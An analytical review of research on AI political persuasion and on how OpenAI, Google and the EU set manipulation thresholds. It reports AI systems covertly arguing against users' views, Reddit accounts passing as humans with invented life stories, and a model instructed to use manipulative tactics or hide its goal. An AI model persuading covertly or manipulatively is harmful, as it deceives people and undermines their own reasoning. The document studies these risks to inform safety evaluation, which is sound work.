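The discount factors in Chen and colleagues' cost model are assumptions and expert guesses. Field experiments could replace them with measurements, but researchers have run very few with AI. The most informative of these is the eight-week chatbot experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla.

### Eight weeks with a stealth chatbot

The experiment had three groups. People in the stealth group didn't have to discuss politics, and their chatbot argued against their view of an economic policy only when the topic came up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and people in one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations.

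The unmodified chatbot is a better baseline here than a blank page. People ask chatbots about the economy anyway, and the answers may change their views even if nobody intended that. A comparison with a blank page would count those changes as part of the stealth chatbot's effect.

Some evidence suggests that the correction is small. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which models told to argue for a side had a large and statistically significant effect, while ordinary informative conversations had no detectable effect. The estimate for ordinary conversations was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. If the same holds for economic policy, an ordinary chatbot and no chatbot are nearly the same baseline.

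In the open-conversation group, one conversation moved people from the same pool by a third of a standard deviation. So the other effect wasn't small because these participants were unusually stubborn, because nobody changes their mind about this policy, or because the survey questions were too crude to detect a change.

### How small is the small effect?

An experiment of this size can't measure 0.034 very precisely. If the 3,160 participants were split equally into three groups, each group had about 1,050 people. The margin of error then depends mostly on how well people's answers before the experiment predict their answers afterwards.

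| Correlation between earlier and later answers | Approximate 95% interval around 0.034 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (no earlier survey) | −0.05 to 0.12 |
| 0.8 | −0.02 to 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 to 0.07 |

These intervals are calculated from the sample size, not taken from published results, and dropout over eight weeks would widen them. They suggest that the true effect could easily be zero or twice the estimate. But even the upper end of the widest interval is only a third of the open conversation's effect, so the open conversation's effect is clearly larger.

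The estimate also combines how often the policy came up with how persuasive the chatbot was when it did. If half of the stealth group raised the topic, an average of 0.034 implies an effect of about 0.07 on those who did. If only one person in ten raised it, the effect on them was 0.34, about the same as in the open conversation. Covert argument is weak in the first case, while in the second it is strong but rarely occurs. The two cases call for different precautions, because in the second a provider could greatly increase the average effect by steering conversations towards politics.

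Whether 0.034 counts as "little effect" also depends on the baseline. It is an average over everyone who got the stealth chatbot, so it should be compared with averages over everyone a human campaign tried to reach. For deep canvassing, one of the best-documented forms of human persuasion, those averages were between 0.01 and 0.04 standard deviations, so the stealth chatbot did about as well. The comparison is loose, since the canvassers discussed prejudice and immigration and researchers measured their effects over a longer period. A provider could also modify a chatbot for all its users at once, whereas canvassers have to go door to door. Among 10 million users who disagree with the provider about a policy, a 1-percentage-point effect would change 100,000 minds.

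### Why the ratio isn't a discount factor

Dividing 0.034 by 0.36 gives 9%, which lies between the lowest and the median of the experts' guesses for advertisements. But a discount factor compares the same persuasion under two conditions, and these were two different kinds of persuasion, so the 9% does not show how much of their survey effect chatbots keep in real use.

The stealth chatbot had to hide its purpose, so it couldn't tell people they were wrong and spend ten minutes explaining why. Hiding its purpose may also have made it more persuasive, since people who don't notice an attempt to persuade them have no reason to resist it. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

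The two groups also received different amounts of argument. The open conversation was devoted to the policy, whereas the amount of argument the stealth group received depended on what they asked. Some of them may have received only a few sentences in eight weeks.

Timing probably favoured the open conversation, because it came at the end, after the weeks with the unmodified chatbot. In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla measured opinion soon after the open conversation, and its effect faded at the same rate, it would have fallen from 0.36 (11 times the stealth effect) to about 0.14 (four times the stealth effect) a month later.

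In percentage points, the ratio is 5% (1 ÷ 21) instead of 9%. Twenty-one points is surprisingly large, because if opinions followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations could move at most about 14% of people across any cutoff. Either many participants were close to the cutoff, or answers to the yes-or-no question were easier to change than answers to the other questions.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. That premise is surely right, and the recruitment trials on Meta support it, but this experiment doesn't test it, because the researchers assigned people to the open conversation rather than offering it. They could have invited a fourth group to the same conversation, with no penalty for declining. Dividing the average effect on everyone invited by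 the effect of the assigned conversation would give a measured discount factor. If 5% of people accepted, and the conversation affected them as much as it affected those assigned to it, the factor would be 5%.

### AI on the telephone

*The Sound of Persuasion*, a study led by the political scientist Ethan Busby, tested AI persuasion by telephone, a medium that campaigns already use. An AI spoke with about 4,300 American adults and tried to change their views on government spending. The study had no human callers, so it can't show whether an AI is more or less persuasive than a phone canvasser.

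*Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment that had no group without a persuasive call. Half of the participants discussed national defence and the other half discussed aid to the poor. The researchers wanted to know whether a male voice persuades people better than a female one, so the right baseline for one AI voice was another AI voice. Using the same prompt for both voices kept the style of argument constant, which even trained actors struggle to do.

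According to a Russian newspaper account, Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), the system transcribed the participant's speech, passed the text to GPT-4o and spoke the reply in one of 14 synthetic voices. The AI asked for the person's opinion and then gave several arguments for the opposite one. Calls lasted two to three minutes. The researchers had told participants to expect an AI, but it didn't identify itself during the call.

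On average, people moved towards the AI's position, and further on defence than on aid to the poor. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive overall. Female voices did worse when they argued for positions that clash with gender stereotypes, but this finding is exploratory and needs further testing.

The average movement is the change in opinion from before the call to after it, so it includes any change from answering the same questions twice. If the researchers asked about both topics after the calls, as they did before, they could fix this without another experiment. The people who discussed defence would then be a control group for opinions on aid to the poor, and vice versa.

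A phone call also limits how much an AI can say. At 150 words a minute, a call of two and a half minutes fits about 375 words from both speakers. If the AI spoke two-thirds of them, it said about 250, fewer than the unconstrained AI's average message in the typed debates against humans. The AI on these calls is therefore a natural version of the constrained AI. Adding trained human callers with the same arguments would show whether the AI is still more persuasive than they are when it can't use so many words.

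Although it was conducted by telephone, this study was closer to a survey experiment than a field experiment. Dolan reports that the participants came from the survey platform Verasight and had first completed an online survey. A campaign's AI would call strangers who weren't expecting it, and many would not pick up.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers from the University of Zurich ran an experiment on people who did not know they were in a study. They used undisclosed AI accounts to argue with users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Gülen (2025) reported in *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* that the AI comments were better than human ones at changing minds.

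The result is weak evidence. The researchers stopped the experiment after a backlash over its ethics and never published a full study that others could check. They compared the AI comments with whatever other users chose to write, rather than with human comments assigned at random. People who post on that forum have asked to hear the other side, which makes them an unusually receptive audience. They report a change of mind by publicly giving an award to the comment responsible, but the award may reflect politeness or good writing as much as a lasting change of opinion.

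The surviving record is mainly the text of the AI comments, which Reddit let the forum's moderators release as an archive. *How Far Did They Go?* analyses how the accounts presented their identities, signalled authority and aligned themselves with the people they were addressing. That analysis can describe the tactics but not measure their effect. The accounts passed as people, so any advantage they had may have come partly from invented life stories, which an openly artificial persuader couldn't use.

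### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns began using conversational AI on real voters before researchers had tested it in the field. In *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), Javaid described bots that campaigns had trained to sound like the candidate. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported just before the November election that a growing number of campaigns were experimenting with such bots. The campaigns give a language model approved material and instructions for engaging voters. It can then hold thousands of text conversations a day, recording what voters care about and in some cases trying to change their minds.

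One user was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in a heavily Republican part of West Virginia, who told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI". He presented the bots as a way to make voters feel heard. The number of conversations may be a reasonable measure of success for a campaign with that aim, but it doesn't measure persuasion.

Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters targeted, that is 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 longer exchanges. An hour of engagement may mean only a few texts with long gaps between them.

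The reply rate is low, but it is about four times the rate at which unpaid people wrote to Chen and colleagues' chatbot. Some of the replies may have been requests to stop, however. If everyone who replied moved by 13 points, which was the AI's effect in the typed debates, the average effect over everyone texted would be 0.22 points. If they moved by 5 points, it would be 0.09. Campaigns' human persuaders have similar average effects late in a general election.

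None of these programs seems to have a published randomized result, so nobody knows whether the texts changed any votes. A campaign could find out fairly easily with the placebo design that canvassing researchers use, by randomizing the topic only after someone replies. Detecting a 5-point effect this way takes about 3,200 completed follow-up surveys. At a reply rate of 1.7%, that means texting 190,000 people if everyone who replies also answers the survey, or 940,000 if one in five does. Comparing everyone texted with everyone not texted would take about 11 million surveys.

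### The argument from missing effects

Without such experiments, Tadepalli looks for traces of AI persuasion in public life and finds none. Tadepalli argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to superhuman persuaders, the effects should be visible by now.

Tadepalli's main evidence comes from the midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements and admitted that these weren't very effective. Republicans spent about 90% of the money. If the advertisements had persuaded voters, there should have been a late swing towards Republicans that the polls partly missed, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli also cites foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread,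 and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

How much this silence counts depends on how likely we would be to notice the effect if it existed. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after = odds before × (chance of seeing nothing if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing nothing if it is false)

An example with invented numbers shows how much seeing no sign of a shift in votes should lower the probability of two claims. Each claim starts at 50%, and we assume that we would certainly see no sign of a shift if it were false. The first claim is that AI shifted the midterms by 5 points. We would have noticed that with a probability of perhaps 90%, so seeing no sign of it lowers the claim's probability to 9%. The second claim is that AI persuades the people who talk to it, but so few do that the total shift was 0.2 points. We would have noticed that with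 a probability of perhaps 5%, so the claim's probability falls only to 49%.

Tadepalli has good evidence against the dramatic claim but almost none against the modest one. The survey experiments support only the modest claim, because they measure effects on people who are already in the conversation.

The polling argument is weak even as a test of larger effects. Persuasion before the last polls would affect both the polls and the result, so only persuasion in the final days could create a gap between them. A four-point miss also has other causes, which may hide a smaller effect in the opposite direction. For example, nobody could tell from the polls and the result whether AI advertising had gained Republicans half a point at the very end, reducing the miss from four and a half points to four.

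The advertisements are also the wrong kind of AI persuasion to test, because they are static messages and the studies that alarm people are about conversations. An AI-generated video replaces one that a production company would have made, so its baseline is an ordinary campaign advertisement. Such advertisements move very few votes late in a general election, so there was no reason to expect AI versions to move many more.

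The evidence on influence operations is subject to selection bias because OpenAI can report only the operations it detects, so an operation that fooled everyone would be missing. Tadepalli's remark that bots on social media don't seem to change anyone's mind has the same weakness, since people would mistake a convincing bot for a person. The first OpenAI report also dates from 2024, before the models that beat champion debaters. Still, better arguments would not have helped those operations, which failed because they had no readers.

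### Attention or trust?

Tadepalli attributes the gap to the studies being "easy-mode persuasion", in which participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly, and trust the AI by default. These explanations lead to different predictions, and researchers have tested the explanation about trust.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to GPT-4.1 for three rounds about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. Some first read a short warning that the model was biased against their party. Their beliefs were corrected 28% less than those of people who read a neutral message, so most of the effect remained. Years of partisan attacks on AI companies might reduce persuasion more than one message does, but distrust of this strength can't make a large effect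 undetectable.

In the texting figures, lack of attention reduces the effect far more than distrust does. Reducing a 13-point effect by 28% for distrust leaves 9.4 points. If only the 1.7% who reply are counted as affected, the average effect over everyone falls to 0.16 points. This calculation does not yet adjust for the weaker beliefs of people who volunteer for studies.

Another possible explanation is that AI changes what people say in surveys but not what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) counts against this, because its AI conversations had sizable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes. But its participants were also in an experiment, so it can't show that people would enter such conversations unprompted.

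If attention is the main obstacle, the missing effects are weak evidence about situations where the AI already has people's attention. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out an AI that controls a platform and can manipulate its recommendations. The stealth experiment covers a related case, a chatbot that people already use. Its small effect is better evidence than the election results because the experiment had a control group. But it tested one policy for eight weeks with a chatbot that waited for the subject to come up, and one that raised the subject itself might be more persuasive or drive its users away.

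## How the baseline sets a capability threshold

AI developers have to decide before releasing a model whether it needs extra safeguards, so they can't wait for field evidence about it. OpenAI, Google and the European Union have each tried to define a dangerous level of persuasion or manipulation. OpenAI first compared models with human persuaders but now sets no baseline. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, and the EU leaves the choice of baseline to developers.

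### OpenAI's human comparators

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to test models for catastrophic risks (OpenAI, 2023). The framework covered persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI defined the first three levels of persuasion risk by the kind of human persuasion a model could match.

| Level | What the model can do | Consequence |
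| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Match a low-quality article | OpenAI may release it |
| Medium | Match typical human content, such as a newspaper op-ed or a conversation with a random person | OpenAI may release it |
| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | OpenAI may develop it further but not release it |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | OpenAI may not develop it further |

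These consequences depended on the model's level after OpenAI had added safeguards.

Models were compared with humans because strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, while a model could produce persuasion up to its own skill level almost for free. OpenAI compared the Medium level to hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce. On this reasoning, a model can pose a risk without being more persuasive than people.

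A model only had to be as persuasive as people to reach Medium, so models had arguably reached it before OpenAI defined it. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which both predate the framework, wrote messages about as persuasive as those of ordinary people.

OpenAI's own tests had similar results. In the GPT-4o system card, a 2024 safety report, OpenAI compared AI-written articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The AI wasn't more persuasive overall but did better in three of twelve cases, and OpenAI rated it just inside Medium. For o1, a later model, graders rated the AI's arguments alongside human replies from r/ChangeMyView. The AI ranked at about the 80th to 90th percentile, and OpenAI again chose Medium. Chen and colleagues object that such ratings don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

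If evaluators treat "no significant difference" as a match, a small study makes the model look more capable, because the study is too imprecise to detect that the model is worse. The same imprecision makes the model look less capable if it has to beat people, because the study can miss a real advantage. Both the "match" rule and the "beat" rule need a stated margin, such as "at most 2 points less persuasive than the human group".

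OpenAI's scale had no level for champion debaters and professional canvassers, who fall between a random person and someone who changes a whole country. A national figure's influence also depends on fame and a large audience, which a typed chat between strangers doesn't test. A model could therefore beat every group of human persuaders in the survey experiments and still be rated Medium, a level at which OpenAI could release it.

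### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer includes persuasion. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria and that many of its risks need society-wide solutions.

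According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some outside critics objected to the removal.

OpenAI didn't justify the removal by comparing models with people. If harm is measured in deaths and financial losses, even a model that had beaten many debaters and swung a national election might not meet the threshold.

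The "net new" criterion contains a baseline because it requires a harmful outcome that nobody could have achieved at the same scale or cost with earlier tools, such as those available in 2021. AI persuasion could fail this test because campaigns could already buy advertising and canvassing in 2021, or pass it because they couldn't hold millions of individual conversations at about five cents each, not counting the cost of recruiting people.

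In May 2026, OpenAI brought manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as risks from the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. It sets three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, so no manipulation test result would cross a threshold. OpenAI's general rule against releasing models with unacceptable remaining risk still applies.

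OpenAI argues that monitoring models after release may address manipulation better than testing them beforehand. Monitoring can reveal who uses a model and for what, which a survey experiment can't. But it works only after misuse has begun, and counting suspicious accounts doesn't measure how many people they persuaded.

### Google's baseline without generative AI

Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation to its safety rules in September 2025. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably cause additional harm on a severe scale. In a footnote, Google defines "additional" as relative to a baseline without generative AI. Google calls the level exploratory.

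Crossing the threshold wouldn't automatically block a release. Google would have to protect the model better against theft and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body would then have to approve the release. Google recommends against costlier security because manipulation causes harm more slowly than some other risks and society can defend itself.

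Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments behind Google's test in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They recruited 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India to consider a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. About a third chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to use manipulative tactics. Another third chatted with the same model when it had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive. The rest turned over cards with arguments that favoured one side.

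The cards are a static message, so the experiments measure how much more the AI persuades people than reading the cards does, rather than its total effect. If a chat of at least five turns takes longer than reading the cards, this difference also includes the effect of spending more time on the topic.

| Topic | Effect on beliefs, compared with the cards | Effect on behaviour, compared with the cards |
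| --- | --- | --- |
| Public policy | Both chatbots changed more beliefs | More people agreed to sign a petition, with no detectable difference in donations |
| Investment | Both chatbots changed more beliefs | More people invested their bonus, with no detectable difference in requests for advice |
| Supplements | The manipulative chatbot reversed more preferences, but the other one strengthened fewer | No detectable difference |

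Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios, which don't show how many people changed. An odds ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 5% to 9.5% or from 40% to 57%. Deciding whether a model "substantially" changes beliefs also requires the percentages.

The paper also warns that results from one country may not apply in another. In 22 of 24 comparisons, outcomes in India differed from those in the United Kingdom or the United States. However, these comparisons combined the chatbot groups with the card group, so they don't show whether the AI's advantage over the cards differed between countries.

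Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model was more effective than the non-AI baseline but not significantly more effective than earlier models. The model didn't reach the alert threshold, which Google sets below the capability threshold as an early warning. A model can therefore beat the baseline without reaching either threshold, and Google still has to decide how far above the baseline a model becomes dangerous.

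### The EU's definition and Anthropic's test

The EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, according to Akbulut and colleagues. A voluntary code of practice adds guidance for developers of the most capable models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, quotes the code's definition of harmful manipulation in its template for these developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The definition covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. The means include persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, particularly in long conversations and where people can't detect the influence.

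The code doesn't prescribe the risk tiers, so each developer has to choose its own baseline. METR wrote example tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control but left the manipulation tiers blank. Under its template, a developer that finds an unacceptable risk can't proceed until it has reduced the risk. If the model is already on the market, the developer must restrict, withdraw or recall it.

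METR's template also lets a developer do less testing if a new model is about as safe as an older "reference" model, which then becomes the baseline. Risk could gradually rise if each model only had to be about as safe as the one before it. METR's draft limits this by requiring the reference model either to predate the code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, or to have gone through a full assessment.

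In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework, had thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but none for persuasion. The company's 2024 comparison of Claude with human writers was therefore not a threshold test. METR lists the comparison as an example of an evaluation that developers could use for harmful manipulation, although it tested written arguments and the code emphasizes conversations.

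### Persuasion and manipulation need different baselines

Google's researchers treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Honest persuasion gives people facts and reasons they can examine, while manipulation tries to bypass their reasoning. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts a model that gives someone facts for a healthcare decision with one that frightens them into a harmful choice.

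That example combines a difference in method with a difference in result, but either can occur without the other. A model could frighten someone into taking a medicine they need, or use accurate facts to talk them into a bad investment. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) argue in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that attempts to reduce harm have concentrated on results. Later work at Google uses the term "process harm" for damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, and "outcome harm" for the harm that follows. Google's threshold covers only outcome harm.

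A test that measures only belief change can't separate honest persuasion from manipulation. In the public policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, 30.3% of the AI's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet it changed beliefs about equally often in both cases.

For persuasion, the useful baselines are no persuasion, a human or an existing campaign method. For manipulation, a better baseline is the same model arguing honestly for the same conclusion:

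effect of manipulation = effect of the manipulative version − effect of the honest version

The Google experiments come close to this comparison. The manipulative version was significantly better at strengthening beliefs about investments and reversing preferences for supplements, but it had no significant advantage on public policy. The other version wasn't a fully honest baseline, though, because it had a hidden goal and still used some manipulative tactics.

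Evaluators can also count manipulative tactics without measuring persuasion. The count would be easier to interpret alongside a human baseline. A model that appeals to fear or guilt in 8.8% of its messages is restrained if human campaigners do so in 20% of theirs, but alarming if they do so in 2%. The Google experiments had no human persuaders to provide this comparison. The count also depends on how well an automated judge can distinguish a manipulative appeal to fear from a fair warning.

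A threshold for willingness to persuade needs no comparison group. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports how often models try to persuade people of harmful ideas when asked. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did so on clearly harmful topics, whereas even the most cautious model tested in August 2025 tried in about a quarter of cases. A developer could require a rate near zero. But a model that refuses may still be very persuasive if someone gets around its safeguards.

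The UK AI Security Institute studies relationship-seeking AI as a form of influence, alongside persuasion and deception. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a researcher at the institute describes studies that followed people over time and found that some wanted more AI companionship while enjoying it less. An evaluation based on a single conversation about a policy would miss this, whatever baseline it used.

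### One set of results, four rules

Suppose a regulator required extra safeguards for any AI that persuades better than its baseline. No single model appears in all the relevant studies, so this example treats their AI systems as one model. The studies also measure persuasion in different units.

| Rule | Comparison | AI's lead | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beats lay people | Random survey participants in typed chat | 8.2 points | Yes |
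| Beats experts | Coached elite debaters in typed chat | 4.1 points | Yes |
| Beats usual campaign practice | A 43-second advertisement on college tuition | 6.8 percentage points | Yes |
| Adds measurable influence in the field | An unmodified chatbot, over eight weeks | 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point | Not shown |

The third rule gave the opposite result for an older model, which Chen and colleagues found about as persuasive as three advertisements. "Not shown" in the last row means that the experiment was too small to measure such an effect precisely, not that AI has no influence in the field.

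The results change when the regulator adds conditions.

| Baseline | Lead of at least 5 points | At least twice as persuasive | Still ahead after ten months | Ahead at human speed and length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random lay people | Yes | Yes (2.7 times) | Yes, over all human groups combined | Probably, by about 4 points |
| Coached debaters | No | No (1.4 times) | Yes, over all human groups combined | No |
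| Advertisement | Yes | No (1.5 times) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Field | No | Not applicable | Not tested | Not tested |

If a rule requires a minimum lead, the verdict can depend on the choice of statistical analysis. The AI's lead over debaters without coaching was 4.6 points in one analysis and 6.0 in another, so the same conversations fail a 5-point rule under the first analysis and pass it under the second. The regulator also has to decide how certain the lead must be. The AI's 6.8-point lead over the advertisement has an interval of about 4 to 10 points, so it passes if only the best estimate must exceed 5 points but fails if the whole interval must.

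A safety rule could instead require evidence that a model is below the threshold. In Google's process, a model that may have reached a threshold gets safeguards unless the company can rule that out. OpenAI has taken a similar approach in some cases. Suppose the field rule required an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. The estimate of 0.034 is too small, but the upper ends of the approximate intervals around it range from 0.07 to 0.12, so nobody could rule out that the AI had crossed the threshold. By this standard, the AI needs safeguards under all four rules.

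After ten months, the AI's lead over the human persuaders was only 1.5 points, so it passes a threshold that requires any lead at all but fails one that requires 5 points. Waiting ten months before every release isn't practical, and an effect that lasts a week is long enough to matter if the conversation takes place just before an election.

Limiting the AI's speed and the length of its messages removed its lead over experts, leaving it about as persuasive as coached debaters. The limited AI's effect was 4.2 points smaller than the unrestricted AI's. Subtracting that from the unrestricted AI's lead over random lay people leaves a lead of about 4 points, though this estimate is rough because the two figures come from different experiments. The unrestricted AI is the better one to test for a dangerous-capability threshold, since someone misusing a model wouldn't slow it down.

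### Strict and lenient baselines

A strict baseline may trigger safeguards too late. If the threshold is set at the best human persuaders, a model could do the work of thousands of ordinary ones for years before crossing it. An evaluator could also keep raising the threshold by giving the human experts more training. Debaters in the 2026 experiments moved opinion by 8.3 points before coaching and 9.7 points after it.

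A more basic problem with field baselines is that a true field test requires people to use the model in ordinary life. If the test finds that the model had a large effect on an election, nobody can undo it. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the model to a few thousand consenting participants before a wider release, as the eight-week experiment did with a modified chatbot.

But such a test would miss many effects that matter. Measuring the effect of a campaign's AI texts by comparing everyone texted with everyone else could take about 11 million surveys. If a model counted as unsafe only when a field study found a statistically significant effect, almost any model would pass as safe because the studies are too small.

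The case for strict baselines is that lenient ones stop being useful for decisions. If models released by 2022 already matched ordinary writers, a threshold at that level can't distinguish them from models that beat champion debaters. Google's cards seem to have the same weakness, since Gemini 3 Pro beat the cards without being significantly more effective than earlier models. Unnecessary safeguards could also do harm by making a model refuse to argue for vaccination or help a student prepare for a debate.

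OpenAI's argument about cost is the best defence of a lenient baseline. A model as persuasive as an ordinary person could still be dangerous if it can talk to millions of people. But this argument depends on the model's reach, which a test of one conversation doesn't measure. To support it, evaluators would also have to estimate how many people would talk to the model and what it would cost to recruit them.

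Developers could resolve part of the disagreement by attaching different consequences to different baselines. A model's lead over lay people in a survey is easy to measure and could trigger more testing. A lead over experts or current campaign methods could trigger stronger protection against model theft and limits on political use. Google's alert threshold similarly prompts further assessment before a model reaches the level that requires a safety case. Developers would still need to raise the threshold for extra testing once every new model crosses it, or that testing would become routine.

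### Added risk when the status quo changes

Many of these rules rest on the idea that a threshold should track how much risk a model adds:

added risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

This accounts for whether someone else would have persuaded the same people anyway, which a comparison of persuasiveness alone does not. But the experiments measure changes in belief, and nobody has a reliable way to convert points on an opinion scale into expected harm.

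The formula also depends on what "without it" means. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline for some of its other thresholds, such as help with biological weapons. Google uses a world without generative AI. A third option is today's world, including every model already available.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a model triggers safeguards. Suppose a regulator requires safeguards when a model would lead 50,000 additional people to believe a harmful falsehood. A developer releases five models in a row, each of which misleads 20,000 more people than the one before. No model crosses the threshold when compared with its predecessor. Compared with a world without AI, the third model crosses it by misleading 60,000 people, and the fifth misleads 100,000.

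A fixed baseline prevents this gradual increase, but it becomes harder to use over time. After a few years, every new model may cross the threshold, including models weaker than those already on the market. Blocking one of them would protect few people if anyone could use a competitor's model instead. The baseline also becomes difficult to measure, because it's hard to find participants whose opinions AI hasn't influenced. The evaluations in Google's cards avoid part of this problem by recreating an AI-free source of information, but they can't recreate participants who have never used a chatbot.

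A moving baseline gives companies an incentive to weaken their safeguards. If one company releases a persuasive model with weak safeguards, every other company's model adds less risk by comparison, and each company can cite the others as a reason to do less. OpenAI limits this in the risk categories it still tracks, which no longer include persuasion. In those categories, it may relax its safeguards in response to another developer only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, it says so publicly, and it remains more protective than the other developer.

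Google uses both kinds of baseline at different stages. It compares a model with a world without generative AI to decide whether the model has reached the manipulation level, but it can consider other public models when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Separating the two decisions keeps a competitor's release from making a model look less capable. But companies still have an incentive to weaken safeguards, because they can acknowledge that a model is dangerous and release it on the grounds that similar models are already available.
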